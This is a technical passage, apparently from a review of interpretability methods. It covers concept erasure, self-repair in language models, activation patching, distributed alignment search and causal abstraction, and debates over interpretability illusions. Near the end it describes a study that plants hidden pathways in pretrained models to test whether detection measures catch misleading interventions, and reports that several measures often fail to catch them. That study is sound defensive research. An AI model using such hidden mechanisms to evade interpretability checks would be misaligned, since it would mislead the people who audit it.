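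Matched controls therefore address only part of the objection. They account for how much the experimenter removed, and sometimes for its variance, but a random direction is unlikely to carry the properties correlated with the target. Elazar and colleagues tried to address this by restoring the correct labels to BERT and retraining its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for four of the six properties and almost fully for part of speech with 45 types. For grammatical relations it reached only 73.8%, which suggests that INLP had also removed information other than the relations themselves.

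Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, used separately trained probes to measure both kinds of failure. They scored each intervention from 0 to 1 on completeness, which is how thoroughly it changes the target property, and on selectivity, which here means how little it changes other properties. The target property was whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, and the interventions were applied to BERT's final layer. INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. A method that used the same classifiers to switch singular to plural, or the reverse, scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity.

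The low completeness score may partly reflect a problem with the idea of removal. In "The boy with the keys", an experimenter can change "boy" to "boys", but English has no version of the noun that is neither singular nor plural. Erasure can therefore put the model in a state unlike any that a sentence would produce. Probes trained on ordinary activations may be inaccurate on such a state, and the model's later layers may respond to it in unusual ways.

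### Compensation by later parts of the model

A model may also compensate for the removal, for example by computing the property again, so a small drop does not prove that the model made no use of the property. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 parts of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points. The word itself was still identifiable, and later layers could presumably recompute its part of speech from that.

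*LEACE* prevents this by erasing the property at the input to every layer, a procedure it calls concept scrubbing. It measured the damage by the number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, where lower is better. Scrubbing part of speech from LLaMA 7B raised the figure from 0.69 to 1.73, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. Predicting each token from its frequency alone would give 2.90. This is good evidence that a general-purpose language model depends on linearly encoded part of speech, but the exact size of the increase should be treated with caution because a cruder eraser raised the figure to 3.24. Part of speech is a very broad property, and *LEACE* did not test narrower concepts.

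Compensation can also hide the importance of a component, such as an attention head or a whole layer. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer's output with its output from another prompt and let all later layers recompute their outputs.

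Removing a layer takes away its direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it, so McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, lowered it less. Together, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss in the middle layers. Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect.

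*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes how the second change can occur. Suppose one component adds 10 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 7, for a net effect of 3. If an experimenter ablates the first component, the second no longer subtracts 7, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 10 even though no backup component has taken over.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally consists of later parts of the model responding in proportion to a change in an earlier signal, through a coupling that already exists in the intact model. They asked four open models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then moved these neurons gradually from their original values towards their values on a matching statement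 with the opposite answer. Of the 81 later directions they examined, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion. In 52 of these, the contribution favoured the original verdict more as the main neurons' signal for it weakened.

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, a small drop can accurately measure how much the answer depends on a component overall. In the example above, that net dependence is 3. But a small drop doesn't show that the component contributed little or that later components didn't respond to it. Most of their evidence comes from the true-or-false task, measured at a single position in the text, and they selected the 81 directions because each promoted or suppressed words related to truth and falsity. They also tested how GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model, identifies the indirect object of a sentence. Seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed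 the same proportional pattern, and all seven moved against the main signal. Other tasks may involve genuine backups.

They also show that setting a neuron to zero, a common form of ablation, may not remove its signal. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart, so the neutral value is 4. Setting the neuron to 0 pushes it past the value for "false", which reverses the signal on the true statement and strengthens it on the false one. Using the neuron's average over many statements comes closer to neutral overall, but can still be far off for a particular pair. To know what an intervention has done to the signal, the experimenter has to choose the new value deliberately, for example by copying it from the other statement in the pair.

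## Replacing a representation to test what it does

Activation patching, also called interchange intervention or causal tracing, copies part of an activation from one run into another. Unlike an ablation, it lets researchers predict which new answer should appear.

### Three runs of the model

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the method with two prompts that differ only in the landmark:

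1. **Clean run:** Give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in", save its activations, and record the probability of "Paris".
2. **Corrupted run:** Give it "The Colosseum is in" and record the probability of "Paris" again. This is now low, because the model's answer is "Rome".
3. **Patched run:** Give it the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of a single MLP block at the landmark's last token, with the one saved from the clean run. Let the later layers continue from there.

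If the model now answers "Paris", the copied activation carried enough information to change the answer. Experimenters usually repeat the third run for every layer and position to find where that information is at each stage. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) illustrate a single patch with a tool they built for non-experts. When they copied the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" into a run on the Colosseum prompt, the answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

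The causal indirect effect measures how far the patch moves the output:

indirect effect = log p(Paris, patched) − log p(Paris, corrupted)

It is "indirect" because the Eiffel Tower prompt can affect this run only through the copied activation. To compare prompts, experimenters divide by the whole gap between the first two runs:

share recovered = [log p(Paris, patched) − log p(Paris, corrupted)] / [log p(Paris, clean) − log p(Paris, corrupted)]

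Suppose the log-probability of "Paris" is −0.2 in the clean run, −5.2 in the corrupted run and −0.7 in the patched run. Corruption lowers the log-probability by 5.0, and the patch raises it by 4.5, which is the indirect effect. The patch therefore recovers 90% of the loss.

The share of the gap that a patch recovers depends on the scale used to measure it. In ordinary probabilities, the same three runs give about 82%, 0.6% and 50%, so the patch recovers only 60% of the gap. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends including a measure based on log-probabilities or logits, because the effects of different components roughly add up in logits. Probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere. Zhang and Nanda prefer the difference between the logits for "Paris" and "Rome", which they normalise in the same way.

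Patches at several layers could each recover 90% of the effect, because the same information passes through many layers on its way to the output. The percentage recovered at one layer therefore doesn't measure that layer's share of the total contribution.

The direction of the patch also affects what it can show. Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Suppose two attention heads each supply the Eiffel Tower's city, and either is enough. Copying one head's output into the Colosseum run may produce "Paris", but replacing that head's output in the Eiffel Tower run with its output from the Colosseum run may change nothing, because the other head still supplies the city.

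Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the landmark's vectors instead of naming another landmark. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. The peak effect of patching the MLP blocks was two to five times as high with noise as with another landmark. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in states it never normally enters, and they recommend using another landmark.

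### What a replacement adds to a removal

If an ablation makes the model stop answering "Rome", it may have removed information about the city or just damaged the model. Damage could make the model output any of thousands of words, so it would rarely produce "Paris". A replacement that does produce "Paris" is therefore much better evidence that the activation carries information about the location.

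Patching also avoids some of the strange states that erasure can cause, because the new value comes from a real sentence. The patched state may still be unusual as a whole, since one part of it comes from a different text.

Whole-state patching copies everything at one layer and position. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum differ in country, age and material as well as city, so patching replaces all of these at once. A successful patch may also reveal little about how the model computes its answer. Copying the last layer's state at the last token will always produce "Paris", because that state already determines the answer. To learn what a particular concept does, the experimenter needs to replace only that concept, early enough that the model still has to compute the answer from it.

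### Replacing only part of a state

Subspace patching changes an activation along chosen axes and leaves the rest alone. Let h_b be the activation in the run the experimenter wants to change, called the base, and h_s the activation in the run that supplies the new value, called the source. If the columns of a matrix P are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace, the patched activation is

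h′ = h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

Here PPᵀ is the projection onto the subspace, so the formula adds only the part of the difference that lies inside it. With a single direction v, this becomes the version that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use:

h′ = h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b)v

If v = (0.6, 0.8), h_b = (5, 5) and h_s = (5, 0), the base extends 7 units along v and the source extends 3. The replacement therefore subtracts 4 units along v from the base, giving h′ = (5, 5) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 1.8). h′ extends 3 units along v, like the source, and still matches the base in the perpendicular direction.

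The experimenter still has to find the right subspace. A probe can suggest one, but the direction that best predicts a concept may not be the one that later layers respond to. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from 2023, learns the subspace from the effects of patching.

If a model finds the more southerly of two cities by comparing their latitudes, as hypothesized earlier, then replacing its representation of Rome's latitude with one of Bologna's should change its choice between Rome and Florence to "Florence". The replacement can come from a source prompt about Bologna and Turin, to which the model answers "Bologna". Neither prompt produces "Florence" by itself, and a patch that only copied the source's answer would produce "Bologna".

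DAS builds many such pairs and computes the answer the hypothesis predicts after each swap. It then keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts P by gradient descent to make those answers as probable as possible after patching. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the model gives the predicted answer. The test pairs should not be used in training. If patching produces the predicted answer for 90 of 100 new pairs, the accuracy is 90%, but guessing between two cities would score about 50%.

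Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a single direction that encodes where names appear in a sentence and confirmed its role with further experiments on the model's components. They also found that a learned subspace can produce the predicted answer through a pathway the model does not normally use.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

The latitude hypothesis is a small algorithm with three variables: the latitude of each city and the answer. DAS looks for the place where the network stores one of these variables. The theory behind it is causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues use to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. There must be a way of translating the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables such that interventions on the two agree. In symbols, for every intervention i that the translation covers,

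τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network and H is the algorithm. The function τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω translates an intervention on the network into the matching intervention on the algorithm. The left side is the result of intervening on the network, running it and translating the outcome with τ. The right side is the result of running the algorithm with the matching intervention.

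Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. The input is four binary digits. The algorithm checks whether the first two digits match and whether the last two match, then answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. In the network, two hidden units represent the result for the first pair. One computes x₁ − x₂ and the other x₂ − x₁, with negative values set to zero. If the digits match, both units are 0. Otherwise, one is 1.

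For the input 1100, both pairs match, so the answer is "yes". For 1010, neither pair matches, so the answer is also "yes". The intervention copies the two hidden units from the run on 1010 into the run on 1100. In the algorithm, the equivalent change sets the first pair to "no match" and leaves the second as "match", so the answer should be "no". The network also answers "no", although both original inputs gave "yes".

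A network could answer all 16 inputs correctly by memorising the answers, so only the interventions test whether it computes the intermediate result. The mapping from states to variables also needs restrictions. Geiger and colleagues warn that if almost any mapping is acceptable, a network may seem to represent far more than it does.

### Editing the board in Othello

*Emergent World Representations* reports an early success for this kind of test. After decoding the Othello-playing transformer's representation of the board, the researchers edited it to see whether the model would choose moves that were legal on the edited board.

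"Emergent World Representations" tested a model trained on Othello games in 1,000 cases, each consisting of a game in progress and one square to change, for example from black to white. At an initial layer and each later one, the edit used gradient descent to adjust the model's activation until a non-linear probe decoded the altered board from it, rather than copying an activation from another game. If the altered board had ten legal moves, say, the error count was the number of illegal moves among the model's ten most probable moves plus the number of legal moves missing from them. The model averaged 2.68 errors per case without the edit and 0.12 with it.

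Some of the altered boards could not arise in any legal game. On these boards, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The model could not have memorised the right moves for such positions, so it must have computed them from the edited board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later achieved similar control by adding vectors along the "mine" and "yours" directions of their linear probe. So the model chose moves using the same linear representation of the board that the probe read. But like the Manhattan taxi model, this network learned only one task, and almost everything in that task depends on the position of the pieces.

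### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried a similar test on a general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completed with "Austin". The model might have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital, or it might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

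To find the intermediate steps, they trained a second network to approximate the model's MLP layers using 30 million features, units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept. Tracing how these features influenced one another suggested two paths, one from Dallas to Texas to Austin and one directly from Dallas to Austin. They ran the same analysis on a prompt about Oakland to find the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento".

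This is good evidence that the model can use its representation of the state to find the capital, but it is only one example. Lindsey and colleagues chose their case studies from the cases where their method worked, and they report that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some replacements with places other than US states also worked, but they needed stronger activation.

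*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) later tested a larger set of 100 questions of the same form, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. For 97 of the questions, an automated method found a group of features representing the middle step. Suppressing these features made the correct answer less probable, and doubling them made it more probable. These results show that the middle step often affects the answer, though this is a weaker test than making the model name a particular new capital.

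*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) tested whether replacing a representation would produce a specific predicted answer, using 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Replacing the model's representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across the 50 questions, the replacement made the predicted answer the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

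The researchers found these directions with a "Jacobian lens", or J-lens. For each word and layer, the lens estimates which change to the activation would most increase the model's tendency to produce that word, now or later, averaged over many texts. The direction for "ant" might already include part of the direction for "6", in which case swapping the animals could change the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the animals worked about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model represents the animal before it computes the number of legs.

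They also split the representation of each middle step into a combination of up to 25 J-lens directions, which typically accounted for 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. On 90 questions, replacing the J-lens part redirected the answer in 61% of trials. Replacing the remainder redirected it in 28%, and in 6% when they prevented the change from spreading back into the J-lens directions. Most of what distinguished one concept from another in the activations therefore had little effect on the answer.

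If several computations use the same representation, replacing it should change the result of each. The same study swapped France for China in prompts asking for the capital, the main language and the continent, and each answer changed to match China. But across 16 such functions, covering countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when its strength was doubled. It worked most often for countries and least often for number words. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens direction, so the model may have stored it in a form that the lens missed.

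The effect of a replacement can also depend on the task. In eight short passages, the researchers swapped the representation of the passage's language, for example from Spanish to French. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language, but it kept writing in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The word "Spanish" was readable from the activations in both cases.

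#### Readable in two places, used in one

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) repeated the Texas experiment on Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly, which were 25 of 46 about US cities and 30 of 51 about cities elsewhere. Using the J-lens, they could read "Texas" at the token "Dallas" from an early layer, and at the last word of the prompt from layer 23 of 34. They then made replacements at each of these two tokens. The table gives the share of trials in which the model named the new capital, at the most successful layer.

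| What they replaced | US cities | Other cities |
|---|---|---|
| State or country, at the city's token | 92% | 98% |
| City, at the city's token | 65% | 85% |
| State or country, at the last token | at most 8% | at most 22% |

At the city's token, replacing the representation of the state worked better than replacing that of the city, and random changes never worked, which supports the two-step account. At the last token, replacing the state's representation mostly failed, even though the state was just as readable there. In the Dallas question, that swap made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento". Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model finds the capital from the state encoded at the city's token and does not use the copy at the last token.

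The second conclusion is less certain than the first. In other experiments, J-lens directions worked well for changing what later tokens receive, but poorly for changing the output at the last token, except near the top of the network. Some of the failures at the last token may therefore come from using the wrong direction. Copying the entire last-token state from a question about another city did change the answer from layer 25 onwards, so by then the answer depended on something in that state.

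The result also depends on which layer is patched. Copying the city token's state from the Oakland prompt changed the answer up to layer 24 but had no effect from layer 25 onward, because the information needed for the answer had already reached the last token. An experimenter who patched only layer 26 at "Dallas" would wrongly conclude that the model never used the city.

A successful swap doesn't rule out a shortcut, as the questions about cities outside the US also show. In 77% of them, the capital became readable at the last token no later than the country did, as we would expect if the model had memorised a link between city and capital. Replacing the country still redirected 98% of the answers. The model can evidently use the country to find the capital, but it may also be able to recall the capital directly from the city.

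A swap may also fail because the direction was poorly chosen. When Zahedi and colleagues used J-lens directions to replace words in antonym and translation tasks, at most 7% of the swaps worked. Copying the word's whole state from another prompt worked in 80–88% of cases, so the model was using information at that token that the J-lens directions did not capture.

### Moving a computation into another prompt

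The Texas and France experiments replaced what the model was reasoning about. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) asked whether the operation could be moved in the same way. If an attention head's activation makes the model add, copying that activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add instead of subtract.

Quirke studied three instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on five kinds of task: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties such as odd and even, dates, and clock times. Before attempting a transfer, Quirke put the heads through three more familiar checks:

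- **Ablation:** Removing the head had to harm one kind of task more than the others.
- **Decoding:** A linear probe had to be able to identify the task from the head's activations.
- **Restoration:** After ablation, putting the head's original activations back while the model read the prompt had to repair most of the damage.

One head in Qwen passed all three tests for clock times. Restoring its activations over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied its activations from a prompt that asked for a time some hours later into one that asked for a time some hours earlier. The log-probability of the answer that addition would give rose by 1.209, but the head was carrying general information about the source prompt rather than a specific instruction to add. Copying activations between prompts that asked for the same operation raised the corresponding score by 1.338, and scores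 for irrelevant answers rose too.

This control preserves the operation and changes the surrounding text. Quirke used three others. One paired prompts that had the same answer but required different operations, to check whether the patch was only making a familiar answer more likely. Another used random changes of the same size. The third copied a prompt's own activations back into it, which should have no effect. To count as a transfer, a patch had to do better than the controls and change which answer the model ranked first.

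In the main results, eight heads or groups of heads passed the first three checks and made their contribution while the model was processing the prompt, but none passed the transfer test.

| Model and task | What Quirke copied | Damage repaired in the same prompt | Change in log-probability of the source operation's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | one head | 82% | +1.209, but +1.338 in the control |
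| Llama, number properties | one head | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | one head | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison | another head | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | one head | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | five heads | 98% | −0.006 |
| Mistral, comparison | one head | 95% | no greater than in the controls |
| Mistral, comparison | five heads | 83% | no greater than in the controls |

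Five of the eight patches had almost no effect or moved the score in the wrong direction, and controls explained the effects of the other three. Restoring exactly what the experimenter removed can therefore repair the damage without showing what a head represents, because the repair would work whether the head carried an instruction to add or just kept the prompt's content available to later layers.

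These eight results come from five combinations of model and task, and Quirke ran the full set of transfer controls on only about eight of the 15 possible combinations, so the results don't give a failure rate for attention heads in general. The test is also demanding, because the second prompt still specifies subtraction and every other part of the model still has access to it. If many heads carry the operation together, replacing one to five of them may not be enough to outweigh the rest.

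Quirke checked whether the methods could detect a transferable operation where one was known to exist. In Qwen, a vector averaged from worked examples raised success on a comparison task from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open. When the prompt asked for the opposite comparison, the same vector never changed the answer. Overriding an instruction worked in a tiny transformer trained on addition and subtraction, but only one of its three training runs produced a compact state that represented the operation. In that run, the intervention raised the rate of answers matching the new operation from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best control. There is no similar case of overriding an instruction in the three large models, so the failures there are weaker evidence that the heads lack a transferable operation than they appear from the table alone.

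## When a successful replacement misleads

A replacement can produce the answer that a hypothesis predicts even when the model does not ordinarily use what the experimenter replaced. The replacement may activate a pathway that normally has no effect, or put the model into a state that no text would produce. The training procedure that finds the subspace to replace may also exaggerate that subspace's effect, or even solve the task by itself.

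### Switching on a dormant pathway

Suppose one layer's state has two coordinates. The state is (1, 0) when the more southerly of two cities is Rome and (−1, 0) when it is Florence. The first coordinate has no effect on later layers. A positive second coordinate would push the answer towards "Rome" and a negative one towards "Florence", but the second coordinate is 0 for every prompt, so the model must get its answer from somewhere else.

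An experimenter now patches along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, with a source state of (1, 0) and a base state of (−1, 0). The source extends 1/√2 along v and the base extends −1/√2, so the difference is √2:

h′ = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, which pushes the answer towards "Rome". Patching the other way gives (0, −1), which pushes it towards "Florence". The direction seems to carry the comparison between the cities, but the model never uses it. Patching the first coordinate alone would do nothing, because later layers don't use it. Patching the second alone or copying the whole state would also do nothing, because the second coordinate is 0 in both runs. The patch works only because v mixes the two coordinates, so the difference between the runs in the first coordinate changes the second, which affects the answer.

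Makelov and colleagues call the first kind of direction causally disconnected and the second kind dormant. MLP blocks have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, each block turns 3,072 hidden values into the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden values have no effect on anything later.

They looked for the problem in sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave the milk to", which GPT-2 Small completes with the name that appears only once. Earlier researchers had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads from layer 9 onwards that use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but those researchers found no significant contribution from it.

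Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in that block's hidden values and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They trained both to make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. The table shows how much each patch reduced the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. A reduction of more than 100% means the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

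| What they patched | Reduction in the logit gap | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden values of the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

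Replacing everything in the MLP block slightly favoured the original answer, while replacing a single direction within it removed nearly half of the gap. That direction lost most of its effect when its disconnected part, which has no effect by itself, was removed. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same removal.

The block might instead contain two real signals about position that normally cancel out, and the patch might change only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because their analysis predicts a direction like this in every MLP block between two components that communicate through the residual stream. If the explanation were right, the model would have to carry cancelling signals almost everywhere.

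Dormant pathways may also explain why other researchers could change a fact by editing a layer's weights even when the fact did not seem to be stored there. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of this kind, so the edit may work by activating a pathway the model had not been using.

#### The reply from the developers of DAS

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that good explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. Its example is a toy network from the original paper that takes a number x, computes the hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which is just x. The third value carries x to the output, so copying it from a run on 5 into a run on 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching along the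 direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5, but it does so by raising the second value, which is normally 0.

Makelov and colleagues' test removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks how much of the effect remains. Wu and colleagues applied it to the third value, whose direction, (0, 0, 1), everyone agrees is sound. The disconnected part of that direction is (0, −0.4, 0.8), because changes along this vector cancel out in the output. Patching along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction loses 80% of its effect.

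The size of that loss depends on whether the remainder is stretched to length 1, the vector length used in Makelov and colleagues' patching formula. Stretching restores the output to 5 for both the sound direction and the misleading one. Without stretching, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, compared with 20% for the sound one. Neither version of the test identifies the right direction in this network, so the objection to using the test as a definition still applies.

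Wu and colleagues also argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, and that a faithful representation may include some of that variation. They accept that patches like the one in the MLP block will be common, but regard this as a fact about geometry. In their view, confirmed cases in real models would be "interesting evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

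They doubt that the MLP result is such a case. The patch switched only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% of these sentences right, so they conclude that DAS failed to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that the logit gap is a better measure because several components supply the position signal. One component would rarely switch the answer alone, but three with effects of this size would do so together.

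Replacing all of the MLP block's hidden values gives good evidence about what the model ordinarily uses, whether or not the patch counts as an illusion. If that replacement doesn't change the answer as predicted, a successful patch along one direction within those values shows what later layers could respond to, but not what the block normally contributes.

The toy network also shows that a network may have more than one explanation. Makelov and colleagues point out that if we rotate the axes of its hidden layer, the misleading direction becomes the one that carries the signal. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the formula x − x + x, which copies its input in two ways. We have more reason to prefer one description in a transformer, because such a rotation would have to mix the MLP block's hidden values with the residual stream.

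### States that no text would produce

Patching can combine values that never occur together, and a dormant pathway is a special case of this broader problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate it with natural states that fill a circle of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the state (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41r from the centre. Given enough pairs, patching will eventually produce a state outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. Grant and colleagues also found that three common kinds of intervention, including a version of DAS, moved activations in real models away from their natural distribution.

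Such divergence is harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect later layers. It can also be harmless if the patch changes only the size of a value and later layers respond only to its sign. Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs, or changes behaviour in ways that appear only in other contexts.

Their worked example is a network that reports "class A" if the sum of three units is above zero. Each unit outputs zero if the value computed for it is negative:

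- unit 1 = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- unit 2 = h₂ − 0.5
- unit 3 = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

Class A has two natural states, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). The first activates unit 1 and the second activates unit 2. Class B also has two, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and neither activates any unit. Unit 3 is therefore inactive in all four states.

A common way to turn B into A is to add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Units 1 and 2 stay at zero, but unit 3 rises to 0.5, so the network reports "class A" entirely because of a unit that no natural A state activates. Adding the same vector to the second B state activates unit 1, as a natural A state can. The network gives the same correct answer both times, but only the second comes by a normal route, and the answers alone would not reveal this difference.

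Grant and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by adding a penalty to DAS that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. But the penalty reduces harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues had no general method for telling them apart. They doubt that any single list of harmless changes is possible, because whether a change is harmful depends on the claim being tested. Someone who only wants to show that a direction can control a model may not care whether the model normally uses the same mechanism.

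#### Planting hidden pathways to see whether tests can find them

A test for pernicious divergence is hard to evaluate when nobody knows which interventions in a real model are pernicious. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) addresses this by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each unit in these pathways responds only when its input exceeds the highest value that any benchmark prompt produces. The models therefore behave the same on those prompts, and switching the pathways off after an intervention shows whether its success depended on them.

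The two tasks were choosing the right verb after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen then checked whether various measures could pick out the successful interventions that had relied on a planted pathway. They scored each measure by how often it ranked one of these interventions above a genuine success, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

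On the pronoun task, two measures of how far the patched activation lies from natural ones scored only 0.21 to 0.46 at detecting misleading interventions. Misleading interventions tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than genuine interventions did, perhaps because a hidden pathway lets a small change alter the answer. An experimenter therefore cannot rule out a misleading intervention by showing that the patched activation looks normal.

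Liu and Chen's own test restricts every later MLP unit to the range of values seen in natural runs that give the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when a planted pathway drove individual units outside their usual range. They treat this as a sanity check, since the test is designed to detect such values. In a harder version, where every unit stayed within its natural range and only the combination was unusual, scores on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. Comparing whole patterns of activity helped in some cases, raising the scores on one 1.4-billion-parameter model to between 0.83 and 0.85, but no method worked reliably on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

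The experiments also show how easily DAS finds a shortcut. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways could drive units outside their usual range, 81–100% of its successes came mostly from those pathways. On verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, where the natural signal is strong, the share was 0.2–7%. In GPT-2 Small, adding a penalty for unusual activity in later layers cut the share on the pronoun task from at least 98.5% to under 5%, but also lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that carried the genuine signal, it succeeded less often, and even with the penalty, at least 92% of its remaining successes on the pronoun task relied on planted pathways.

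These results show that a successful replacement can mislead, but not how often it does. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on units outside their natural range. When Liu and Chen kept DAS from using the direction it normally selects and the main direction of variation in Qwen2.5-7B's activations, the answer depended heavily on out-of-range activity in 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement. The low rate elsewhere is only partly reassuring, because the same threshold detected 80–94% of the planted cases with out-of-range units but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination of values was unusual.

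### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

Replacing only the component of the residual stream along Makelov and colleagues' direction reduced the logit gap by 140.7%, while replacing the entire residual stream reduced it by 123.6%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that the extra effect usually comes from the objective used to train the direction, so it is not good evidence that the direction isolates the concept more cleanly than the full residual stream does.

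Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w measure how strongly each coordinate pushes the answer. If the patch is small enough for the answer to change in proportion to the activation, which is what "to first order" means, then

effect of patching the whole state ≈ w·Δ

effect of patching along a direction d ≈ (w·d)(d·Δ)

If we split the space into perpendicular directions, the effects of patching them one at a time add up to the effect of patching the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the remaining directions have a combined effect in the opposite direction. If a learned direction has 3.0 times the effect of the whole state, the rest must add up to about −2.0 times the effect of the whole state.

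Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Patching the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does patching along the first axis, the only one on which the two runs differ. But patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w, roughly (0.92, 0.38), has an effect of about 1.21, and patching along the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of about −0.21. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the first axis because patching along it also moves the second coordinate by 0.35, a change the input doesn't make, since the source and the base have the same value there.

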